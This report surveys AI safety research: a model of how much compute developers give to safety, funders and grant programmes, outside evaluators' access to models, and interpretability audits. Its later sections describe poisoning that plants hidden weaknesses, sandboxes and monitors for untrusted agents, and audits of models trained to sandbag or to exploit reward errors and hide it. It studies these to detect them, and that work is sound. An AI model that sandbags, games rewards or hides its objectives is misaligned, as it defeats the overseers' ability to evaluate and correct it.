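The first term, *h*, is the danger of running a model for a month at its current level of capability. The second is the danger of making models more capable, which grows with the speed of progress. *S* is the safety knowledge researchers have built up, and each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves all later danger. If *H* is the total danger over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a probability of 75% corresponds to an *H* of 1.39.

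Taking compute for safety research from customers gives them less service without delaying new capabilities. Taking it from capability research slows progress, and Gan finds that each percentage point delays the end of the takeoff period by about 0.11 months. Safety researchers then have more time before each more dangerous model arrives, so a point taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than a point taken from customers. But customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes.

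Where the compute for safety should come from depends on how useful those chips are for serving customers. If they can all switch to serving customers, the customers' share of compute jumps to 95% at the end of the takeoff period. Delay then loses a lot, and it is better to take the compute from customers. If the chips are no use for serving customers, the share stays at 45%, delay loses little, and capability research should give up compute too. The two sources are equally good when the customers' share after takeoff would be 63.5%. This threshold is for the share after development has finished and is not a target for how a developer should divide its compute today.

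Gan's main policy limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If compute is divided the same way throughout that period, safety research can get 14.8% of it, up from 5%, while customers' share falls to 35.2%. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%.

Better timing reduces the risk further, to 51%. The developer starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and steadily lowers that share, returning to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and early compute is worth less to customers because there are fewer chips and the models are weaker. If the starting risk is 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%. In both cases, all the extra compute comes from customers' share. Cutting capability research as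 well would have lowered the risk by less than one more percentage point.

### How far to trust the compute results

The 75% and 25% are assumptions, and the 51% and 14% follow from other assumptions. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a twelve-month pause at the start would cut a 75% risk to 40%. The 40% also comes from the AI Futures Project's example, but there it is the risk under a system of risk limits, and Gan chose to treat it as the result of a pause. The main calculation assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger continued at full strength afterwards and faded only as knowledge grew, the probability of catastrophe under the constant-share policy would be above 99%.

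The advice about who should give up compute also depends on how much capability research already has. Slowing that research causes less delay when its share of compute is large. Above a 64% share, research should give up compute whatever customers could do with the freed chips. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73% of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. But the 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the true research share could be below 64%.

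The answer also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. The threshold falls to 43% under one assumption Gan tried, and customers should then give up the compute even if the freed chips are useless to them. It rises to 240% under another, which is an impossible share, so capability research is always the better source. Capability research also becomes the better source in every case if the regulator accepts a loss to customers of more than about 30%, because each further cut in service hurts them more than the last.

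The conclusion about timing is better supported. Safety research takes time to produce results, and those results protect only against what comes later, so a developer that waits for dangerous models before expanding its research gets less protection from the same compute. Competition could still change the policy, because the model uses the twelve-month limit in place of rivals. Gan covers competing labs in a separate paper.

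### Minimum shares

Several proposals set a minimum share for safety research without this kind of calculation. In a 2024 *Science* article, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) over four years. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed eventually requiring American developers to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research.

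These percentages are shares of different totals. Bengio and Hinton's third is a share of research spending. In Gan's starting position, safety and capability research together take 55% of compute, so a third of that would be about 18% of all compute. The AI Futures Project's 25% is a share of all compute and leaves at most 5% for capability research, so safety research would have at least five times as much compute as capability research. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute and would have to rise more than fivefold to reach a third.

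OpenAI did not carry out its pledge as announced. It dissolved the team responsible, Superalignment, in May 2024 after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20%.

Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, the share of its compute going to this research would have shrunk, because the pledge covered 20% of only the compute it had secured by mid-2023. If the company's compute doubled every year, the same chips would make up 2.5% of the total three years later. The 20% compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring system doesn't replace the pledge, which was for research.

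A legal minimum would be harder to drop than a company's promise, but the United States has none. Six AI and chip companies committed to monitoring their models and to independent audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. As Gan points out, the accord doesn't set aside any compute for safety research.

### Why auditors would struggle to check a minimum

Suppose a law requires a developer to use 25% of its compute for safety research, and the developer now uses 5%. It could meet the requirement without changing any experiments by counting its work on instruction-following, which serves both safety and capabilities, as safety research.

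A program that reliably spots errors in an AI system's work would be just as hard to classify. It can catch dangerous mistakes, but it can also score that system's answers during training and so make the next model more capable. The AI Futures Project thinks that most research is probably a mixture of safety and capability work, and that developers know far more about their own projects than a regulator could. Current accounts wouldn't reliably show how much compute goes to each kind of work. Anthropic assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and Gan notes that its 6% estimate relied on best-effort labels for one week of work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators check such figures, which would help with accuracy but wouldn't define what counts as safety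 research.

The AI Futures Project's solution is to check whether developers publish their research instead of checking what the research is for. Developers would publish the results and most of the code from all research whose compute counts towards the minimum. A developer that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. This would discourage cheating, just as it discourages developers from funding safety research.

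Requiring publication might lead developers to run their safety research on older systems. Researchers learn most from experiments on the newest models, but a developer won't want to publish the code behind them. The AI Futures Project would therefore let auditors approve exceptions, for example for code that reveals a model's design, as long as any capability advances became public. It would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capability research, and raise the minimum only if the work proved useful.

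Fixed shares also adjust poorly as the danger changes. The AI Futures Project expects them to slow progress mostly while models are less capable, although slowing it would be more valuable later, when models are more dangerous and better able to help with safety research. It would prefer to limit each developer's total risk, but accepts that this would depend on outside assessors' judgement and would be easier for a government to abuse. IFP, an American think tank, proposes leaving resources where they are until automated AI research crosses a defined danger threshold. Developers would then have incentives to move compute and staff into safety research or into wider use of existing AI. This would avoid moving resources too early, but someone would have to define and measure the threshold before models reached it.

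## How money, compute and access reach researchers

Alignment and interpretability researchers who don't work for a frontier developer can get money from governments, foundations, AI companies and investors. These funders differ in how they choose projects and what conditions they attach. Some experiments also need access to models that only the developers have.

### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has completed one round of grants from the Alignment Project, the international fund it launched in July 2025. The round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, or about one in 13 of all those submitted. The average grant was about £450,000. The fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million (about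 $36 million) by February 2026, when UK AISI announced the awards, because OpenAI, Microsoft and several others had joined. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

UK AISI's *How to apply* describes a two-stage selection process. The institute first judged short proposals on their relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their plans with an expert sponsor, and a panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the results. Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria. The published timetable left only a week after the deadline for short proposals to read 800 of them and choose the shortlist.

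Most projects funded by UK AISI last a year. The institute pays its grants monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. A university can usually cover salaries while it waits for the money, but an independent researcher or a new company may not be able to. The institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases, but it doesn't negotiate the terms of its funding agreement.

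Many of the projects are exploratory work that developers have little commercial reason to support. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI systems. One of their questions is what a system should remember and forget, since a designer can make an AI system forget things, which an employer can't do to a person. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a new training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. This might let developers predict where training will end and steer it towards models that behave well. The team will also test whether a change in model design speeds up training and improves performance, so the project could advance capabilities as well as safety.

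In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer, and in March UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* told researchers to expect it. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says, without giving a reason, that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though other academic grants should follow.

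The most plausible explanation is a loss of staff. UK AISI's alignment team ran the fund, and in 2026 several of its members, including the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, left to start their own research organisation. Disappointing results are a less likely cause, because one-year projects announced in February could hardly have finished. Money may also have been short, since £12 million of the first round's £27 million came from a late increase. These explanations are all inferred from the timing. Whatever the cause, researchers who had planned around a summer deadline lost it, and a university can't easily hire people for a field if it has to rely on a fund that may not reopen.

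### AI Forge

AI Forge is the American government's programme for the research on interpretability, control and robustness that the White House called for in July 2025. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) developed it with the National Science Foundation. DARPA's research plan for the programme, *AI Forge*, argues that military and intelligence agencies need AI systems that work where lives are at stake and can meet strict certification standards. Companies neglect the necessary research because it has no immediate commercial payoff. DARPA hopes that university teams can reduce the risk of this research enough for companies to invest in it.

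The plan set out 15 research challenges, five each on interpretability, control and robustness. One interpretability challenge is to find which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision and predict how they will behave under stress. One control challenge is to design sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can do, on the assumption that the agent can't be trusted. Checking every action in advance would make the system too slow, so DARPA suggests requiring prior approval only for high-stakes actions and having monitors review the rest afterwards. One robustness challenge is to limit how much any suspect part of the training data can influence a model. Researchers have found that an attacker can plant a hidden weakness with a small, fixed number of manipulated training files, however large the training set, and nobody can check all the data.

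Government officials and eight frontier AI companies agreed on the challenges at a workshop in January 2026. A governing council chooses the projects. University teams submit a five-page proposal, the council invites some of them to a "Pitch Day", and the nonprofit Riverside Research then negotiates contracts with the winners. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the programme's public site, gives the main conditions:

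- Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, and each can submit one proposal per cycle. A university with four good teams has to pick one.
- The lead researchers must be American citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign nationals can take part if they get approval.
- Each project lasts 12 months. The budget limit in the first cycle was $1.5 million, including overheads but not cloud computing, which teams request separately.
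- Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence.

The licence suits research that the market neglects, because it lets every developer use the result. The citizenship rule bars many AI researchers at American universities from leading a project. The short awards favour existing teams, since a doctoral student needs several years of funding. When the programme invited universities to register in June 2026, the programme manager Matthew Marge described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more in a letter, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. The first cycle's limit was therefore at the lower end of what universities had been told to expect.

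DARPA reports that nearly 130 universities responded. In August, AI Forge's site listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. By November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* showed a second cycle with nine challenges in four areas. The new area, assurance, concerns how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change, and a new control challenge covers AI systems that carry out research and development themselves. The site still listed no awards, 16 months after the White House published its plan. There is no public evidence yet that AI Forge has paid for any research, though the council may have chosen winners without listing them.

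### Coefficient Giving and Resolution

Coefficient Giving, the foundation that supplies more than half of the charitable money for AI safety, now gives money much faster than it used to. It reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The foundation approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. He is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

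Its largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit formerly called Sequent that Irving and colleagues founded. Resolution is guaranteed $108 million and will get another $52 million if it hires well enough and needs the compute. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The full $160 million is more than four times what the Alignment Project awarded to its 60 projects combined.

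Resolution's founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They want reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in tests will also behave well on long tasks in the real world. One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the probability of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerably low level with enough training. Such a proof may not show how much training is enough, and the answer could be more than anyone can afford. Resolution hopes to prove a guarantee under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training closer to those assumptions. It doesn't expect to prove one for neural networks as they are.

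The two founding groups, UK AISI's team and Timaeus, need each other for this. UK AISI's team worked on methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Game theory may show that honest argument is the best strategy in a debate, but that doesn't help if training never leads the systems to adopt it. Timaeus studies which strategies training can reach. The founders accept that every line of their research could fail.

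There is little evidence that the British government lost its alignment team because it pays too little. *Reflections on AISI* (2026) attributes Irving's departure to a family move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. Irving doesn't mention pay, calls the institute a favourite job and thinks government friction there has fallen in many ways. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, though it can't match the shares that frontier developers give their staff. Higher pay may have mattered to others who moved.

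The Alignment Project's largest grants were £1 million, usually for a year, while Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and a lot of compute for AI agents that would do much of the research. If each researcher cost $1 million a year, including compute, a staff of 60 would spend Resolution's whole grant in two years and eight months. To support such an organisation, a government would have to offer much larger grants that last several years, as well as better salaries.

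The government was also slower. UK AISI opened applications on 30 July 2025, planned to make its decisions in November and announced the awards on 20 February 2026, almost 30 weeks after it opened the fund. Open competition caused part of the delay, because any researcher in the world could apply to the Alignment Project and expert reviewers compared the proposals. Coefficient Giving knew whom it wanted to support and could talk to them directly. The foundation's method works well when its staff judge people well, but it puts good researchers whom nobody there has met at a disadvantage, and a mistake by one or two people can now cost tens of millions of dollars.

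### Fortunes made from OpenAI and Anthropic

More charitable money may come from the AI companies' success. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth roughly $130 billion. The foundation pledged $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", a broad category that includes making AI systems safe. It did not say how it would divide the money between them or give a timetable. The $250 million expected from the foundation in 2026, according to the funders' bulletin, is 1% of the pledge.

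Anthropic's founders could become equally important funders. In the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He said employees had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which Anthropic had promised to match. The founders' pledge isn't limited to AI safety. Its value depends on Anthropic's share price, and donors may take years to sell shares and choose recipients. Coefficient Giving is preparing for many new donations but says their size and timing are unclear.

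A fifth of the OpenAI Foundation's pledge, spent on alignment and interpretability over ten years, would come to $500 million a year, about as much as all the listed charities gave to AI safety in 2025. Coefficient Giving argues that grants made today are worth more than the same grants in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well.

### Company grants and venture capital

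AI companies also support outside researchers directly, often with free use of their products. In August 2026, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models (training them further on new examples). Credits are cheap for the company because it pays only for the computing, and researchers who use Tinker may stay as customers. Credits don't cover salaries, so they mostly help people who already have a job.

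Thinking Machines publishes open-weight models, and the research topics it suggests reflect that. One proposed experiment would train a model in defensive computer security, such as finding and fixing flaws, and measure how much its ability to attack also improves. If defence improved much more than attack, a company could release the model with less risk. Another would remove dangerous material from the training data and test whether someone could still teach the model the same skills afterwards. The answers would be useful to everyone, not only to companies that release open-weight models. These credits don't let researchers study the inside of OpenAI's or Anthropic's latest models.

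Venture investors offer far larger sums and want shares in return. Goodfire, an interpretability company, announced in February 2026 that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. If that valuation included the new money, the investors bought 12% of the company. A tenfold gain on their shares, the sort of success venture funds look for, would require Goodfire to be worth $12.5 billion.

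A company needs paying customers to reach that value. An AI developer might pay for a tool that finds the cause of a fault inside its model and removes it. A biology company might pay to learn what a model trained on DNA has discovered, and Goodfire has worked with biologists on this kind of problem. Investors therefore push interpretability towards methods that work on a customer's model within a few years, and away from slower work or results that a competitor could copy.

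Companies have commercial reasons to fund some basic research, which attracts good staff and may lead to products. Cammarata's audit was basic research, and anyone can build on it. If researchers found that no available method could make very capable AI systems safe, the discovery would be extremely valuable to society but hard to sell, so companies have less reason to fund the search for it. Resolution's grant covers that search, because its stated aims include finding evidence that alignment is hard.

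The Alignment Project tried to combine grants with private investment. Its backers include venture investors, and it can offer grantees private investment to turn their research into a business. This could help a team whose method is ready for customers, but not a mathematician whose result is a theorem.

### Access to models

Most outside researchers study the best models through the same public interface that customers use. They can send prompts and read the answers, which is enough to test for sycophancy or check whether a model will help with a crime. They can't see the parameters or what the neurons are doing, and they usually can't see the training data. One of AI Forge's challenges is to use this limited access to work out why an agent failed after a long series of actions.

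Researchers can study the internals of open-weight models, as Cammarata did with Qwen3-32B. But the best open models lag behind the best closed ones, and even further behind the models developers use internally. A fault that appears only in the most capable systems may therefore not exist yet in any model whose internals outsiders can study.

Irving left Google DeepMind in 2023 believing that most of the safety research worth doing needed a developer's models and compute, and now calls that belief "a bad take". Some work is best done inside a company, such as experiments with the largest reinforcement-learning runs or the full internals of a frontier model. But Irving thinks company researchers easily come to believe that the work they are best placed to do matters most. OpenAI makes a similar division in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. It reserves research that needs frontier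 models and a lot of compute for developers, and wants outsiders to explore theories that would still matter if today's methods stopped working.

That division is becoming less clear. Theorists used to need little more than time and colleagues. Resolution plans to have AI systems do much of its mathematics, so its progress will depend on access to the strongest models. Developers now keep some of those to themselves for long periods. Resolution expects a developer may refuse to share an unreleased model with an organisation that can't protect it from theft. In some cases the developer may not be free to decide alone. Good security is expensive. A large organisation can spread the cost over many projects, but a three-person university group can't.

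Both leading American developers have begun to let a few outsiders work almost as employees. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

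OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's arrangement gives one organisation broad access, while OpenAI's gives four organisations narrower access. Broad access is better for finding unexpected problems, since an assessor with a fixed scope may notice something worrying and have no right to pursue it. Four assessors with different methods are more likely to catch each other's mistakes, and Goodfire in particular can examine a model's internals. OpenAI has the right to remove confidential information, and how much that covers depends on what it treats as confidential. A delay may matter more than a redaction if OpenAI releases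 the model in the meantime.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare them in a way that neither company can. But it is there because they agreed to it, whereas a bank examiner has legal powers and the bank can't end an examination because it dislikes the findings. Both arrangements cover assessment of the companies' own models and practices, so an outside scientist with a good idea for an experiment on an unreleased model still has to join a developer or persuade one to help.

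### Conflicts of interest

OpenAI pays for a fifth of the Alignment Project. The institute that runs the project also tests frontier models and relies on developers for early access to them. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence which projects are selected. The timing supports this, because expert reviewers had already assessed the proposals when OpenAI's contribution allowed the fund to support more of them. The contribution is also small for OpenAI, about 0.15% of what it spent on research compute in 2024. The fund's rules would still let a company score applications by its own criteria in a later round. The fund could easily exclude companies from scoring and let them contribute only to a common pool.

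The fund's advisers have interests too. UK AISI lists Yoshua Bengio among the experts who guide the fund's direction, and one of the 60 grants went to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded. LawZero is developing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as few aims of its own as possible, checks them. The project fits the fund's purpose well, and there is no evidence that Bengio helped choose it. A small field can't avoid such overlaps, because most of the people best able to judge alignment research also do it. The fund can publish who withdrew from which decision, but its application guidance has no rule about this.

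DARPA tells AI companies that taking part in AI Forge will help them "shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". The companies know best which tests are practical, but they have a conflict of interest because they would prefer tests that their products can pass. The government may one day use these tests to decide what to buy.

The largest conflicts of interest are among funders whose new wealth is mostly shares in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's main asset is its share of OpenAI, and the pledges from Anthropic's founders and staff consist mostly of Anthropic shares. If a grantee showed that frontier development should stop for two years, those shares would probably fall in value, leaving the funder with less money to grant. Coefficient Giving is further from the companies, but one of its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic's first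 funding round in 2021. These conflicts can matter even if no funder interferes, because an organisation that hopes for money from Anthropic's shareholders may be a little more careful about what it writes.

Resolution's founders decided against joining an AI company partly because "we might need to yell": from outside, they could warn the public more freely if alignment proved too difficult. They expect to need much more money than they have received from Coefficient Giving, currently their only funder, and they mention the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's sale of shares as signs that more may be coming. They could protect themselves by taking long grants with few conditions from several funders, so that losing one wouldn't close the organisation.

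Resolution is one of several organisations that depend on Coefficient Giving, which is also giving Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, advises the Alignment Project. Epoch AI, whose estimates of compute and spending many researchers and journalists use, is getting $68 million over three years. These organisations' independence from the AI companies is valuable, but they are less independent of Coefficient Giving, their main funder. If it is wrong about which risks matter, few well-paid researchers will have an incentive to say so.

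Assessors also have commercial conflicts. Goodfire examines OpenAI's models and sells interpretability tools to the industry, so OpenAI is a possible customer. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025. Goodfire could be fair to both companies, but readers of its reports should know about both relationships.

### Whether people or money are scarcer

Large funders mostly say they lack people. Coefficient Giving sees more promising projects than people to work on them, and the main limit on its own work is staff time. Resolution reports a shortage of experienced researchers who could help found new organisations, and admits that recruiting them may make the shortage worse. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of supervision, so it will train few replacements for the researchers it recruits.

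The Alignment Project's experience suggests the opposite. UK AISI turned down more than 700 applications. Many may have been weak, but it rejected 41 proposals even after shortlisting them and helping to improve them. Stronger evidence comes from OpenAI, which said its grant increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the fund could support, so good projects lacked funding at the time.

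A shortage of grants and a shortage of people to fund can exist at the same time because they concern different people. A university researcher with a good one-year project and a salary already paid needs only a modest grant, and there seem to be more such researchers than grants. Few people can lead a team of 50, and a foundation that wants to spend a billion dollars a year has to find them or spend its staff's time on thousands of small awards. The cancellation of the Alignment Project's second round was therefore a loss even in a year of record charitable giving, since money for small academic grants became scarcer while money for large organisations became easier to get.

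A big grant also adds fewer researchers to the field than it pays for. Irving and colleagues were already doing alignment research at UK AISI and Timaeus, so the gain from Resolution is the extra work they can do together and with more compute, minus the work their old employers can no longer do. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries and hopes that staff of frontier AI companies will leave to start their own projects. Those who leave capability research would add to the field, but those who leave a developer's safety team already work in it and would only make it more independent. Some of the money will also go into higher pay, as Goolsbee's argument implies.

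Compute might ease the shortage. Chen and colleagues' agents could already improve alignment training when they could test whether they had succeeded. Resolution wants to extend this to theory, where a proof serves as the check. But AI systems are still worse than the best researchers at deciding which theorem is worth proving or which experiment to run, and their mistakes in these choices are hard to spot. An experienced researcher with a thousand agents could achieve far more than one without them, but someone would still have to tell real progress from work that only looks like progress, and would have much more to check.

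## What the research has delivered so far

Funders of alignment and interpretability research want it to help predict, detect or correct what AI systems do. Researchers can now describe many parts of a network accurately and train away some specific faults. They have had less success predicting a model's behavior from its internals.

### From a model's activity to a claim about its behaviour

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which reads and adds to a shared, long list of numbers called the residual stream. A neuron adds *a* × **w**, where *a* is its activation, a number that depends on the text, and **w** is a list of numbers fixed after training. Researchers can therefore study which passages make *a* large and which words become more likely when the model adds **w**.

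A neuron's effect on a model's output can be easy to understand even when the inputs that activate it look unrelated. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that makes the word "John" more likely, both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

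Such a description is only a hypothesis, because a neuron can be active during a behaviour without helping to cause it. To test it, researchers can ablate the neuron by setting *a* to zero and measure how the model's predictions change. They can also steer the model by adding a chosen list of numbers to the residual stream and check whether its behaviour changes as expected. If ablating a neuron doesn't change the predictions, the neuron may still be relevant, because others may do the same job. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons mostly represent concepts related to that fact.

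In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied this process to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sends each word to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts. They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations each time the model ran. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so its performance depended mostly on the remaining 7.8%. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only a neuron's description, a separate model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

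A harder test was to replace the neuron with its description. The researchers ablated a neuron, had a model use the description to estimate its strong activations word by word, and put those estimates back into the network. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). These are good results for individual neurons, but funders of safety research mostly want to know how the whole model behaves.

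### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test an auditing method by hiding a fault in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score answers during post-training, and to conceal this. One of the invented errors was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. *AuditBench* (2026), a comparison of auditing tools, reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective.

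The three successful teams had the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The extra access clearly helped, but the experiment didn't isolate the contribution of interpretability, because the teams also searched the training data and tried to provoke the model into revealing the planted fault. A team that found a document describing the fault would have little need to examine the model's neurons.

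Later audits were less encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that deliberately did badly on ability tests. Prompting alone wasn't enough to identify them. Some methods that examined the models' internals looked promising, but the researchers tried several of these only after learning which models were sandbagging. With ten models and one team of auditors, they couldn't estimate how often a method would succeed.

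A newer tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that it beat every earlier interpretability tool at extracting information that models had learned to conceal. In a game where the model had to conceal a word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool. But on only two of the three tests did it match or beat the best method that had no access to the model's internals. That method was simply to have the model continue the user's side of the conversation from an opening such as "The secret is".

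Access to a model's internals can even make an audit worse. *How to train your model organism* (October 2026) describes medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. An AI auditor questioned each model and could also spend some of its limited turns on three interpretability tools. All three helped it find racial bias, but one of them, steering, lowered its recovery score for age bias by 0.21. Without the tools, the auditor did better on models that mentioned their bias more often in writing (correlation 0.79), so auditors most need internal tools for models that don't mention their bias.

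Experimenters know the right answer when they plant a fault in a model, but planted faults may be unusually easy to find. A fault created by briefly training a model on one odd behaviour can leave clearer traces than one that develops during ordinary training. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* programme is funding a contest in which one group of researchers builds deceptive models and another must detect the deception without knowing its form. This will guard against auditors looking only for what they expect, though the deception will still be planted.

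### Predicting faults that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three interpretability tools on faults that arose naturally. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collected 30 answers to each. An AI investigator picked out unexpected behaviour and tried 5 to 15 changes to the prompt to find the cause.

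In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short computer program. The function `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The program's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 answers.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a prediction test. A second AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the change would alter the behaviour. A change counted as altering the behaviour if the experiment had shifted its frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not altering it if the shift was 15 points or less. In some runs Opus had only the conversation, while in others it could also make up to five requests to an activation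 oracle, to a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, or to a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into simpler components.

None of the tools improved the predictions for either Gemma or the smaller Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

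The tools changed Opus's answers. They sometimes revealed something useful, such as an association the model had memorised, but they misled Opus often enough to cancel the gain. Their output almost always mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. For changes that altered the behaviour, the tool that writes descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. For example, the output could show that a model was representing "minimum" and "range" without showing that the first had caused a mistake about the second.

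This is the best evidence so far about what internal access adds to an explanation of ordinary behaviour. It is discouraging, but limited in scope. Unlike real auditors, Opus couldn't ablate or steer anything, because intervening would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Real auditors may also be looking for a model that conceals its reasons, which would make the conversation less informative than it was here.

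### The dispute over readable neurons

Until recently, most interpretability researchers thought individual neurons were the wrong place to look for concepts. Early work on image models had found a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons. Anthropic therefore looked for concepts as directions in the space of all activations when it studied its Claude 3 Sonnet model in 2024.

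The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, which learns to rewrite a list of activations **x** as approximately

*f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …,

where each **d** is a fixed direction and nearly all the *f*s are zero for any given piece of text. If training goes well, each direction stands for one recognisable concept. But researchers are then studying an approximation of the model, and its errors may hide what they are looking for.

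In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that interpretability was in a race with AI capabilities. He thought extremely powerful systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. The audits described above are still far from that standard, with a year or less to go.

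Google DeepMind's interpretability team was less hopeful about sparse autoencoders, the main method. In March 2025 it reported that they were worse than a simple classifier at recognising harmful prompts, and it cut back its work on them. In December Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced the team's wider move towards practical problems. Nanda (2025) supported the move in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with an example from Anthropic's work on whether Claude can tell when it is being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

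The late-2026 claims about neurons challenge the reason for that retreat. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the best-known evidence for superposition was a misreading, partly of Cammarata's own earlier work. The image model in that work, InceptionV1, had design problems that made its later layers hard to understand. Cammarata retrained it with modern design improvements, keeping the size and data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the old model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the new one.

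Many neurons that seem to mix concepts may have expanded from one concept to related ones. Cammarata's example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the final neuron might think the combination was arbitrary. Shone and Dunlap's results also support this explanation, since in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

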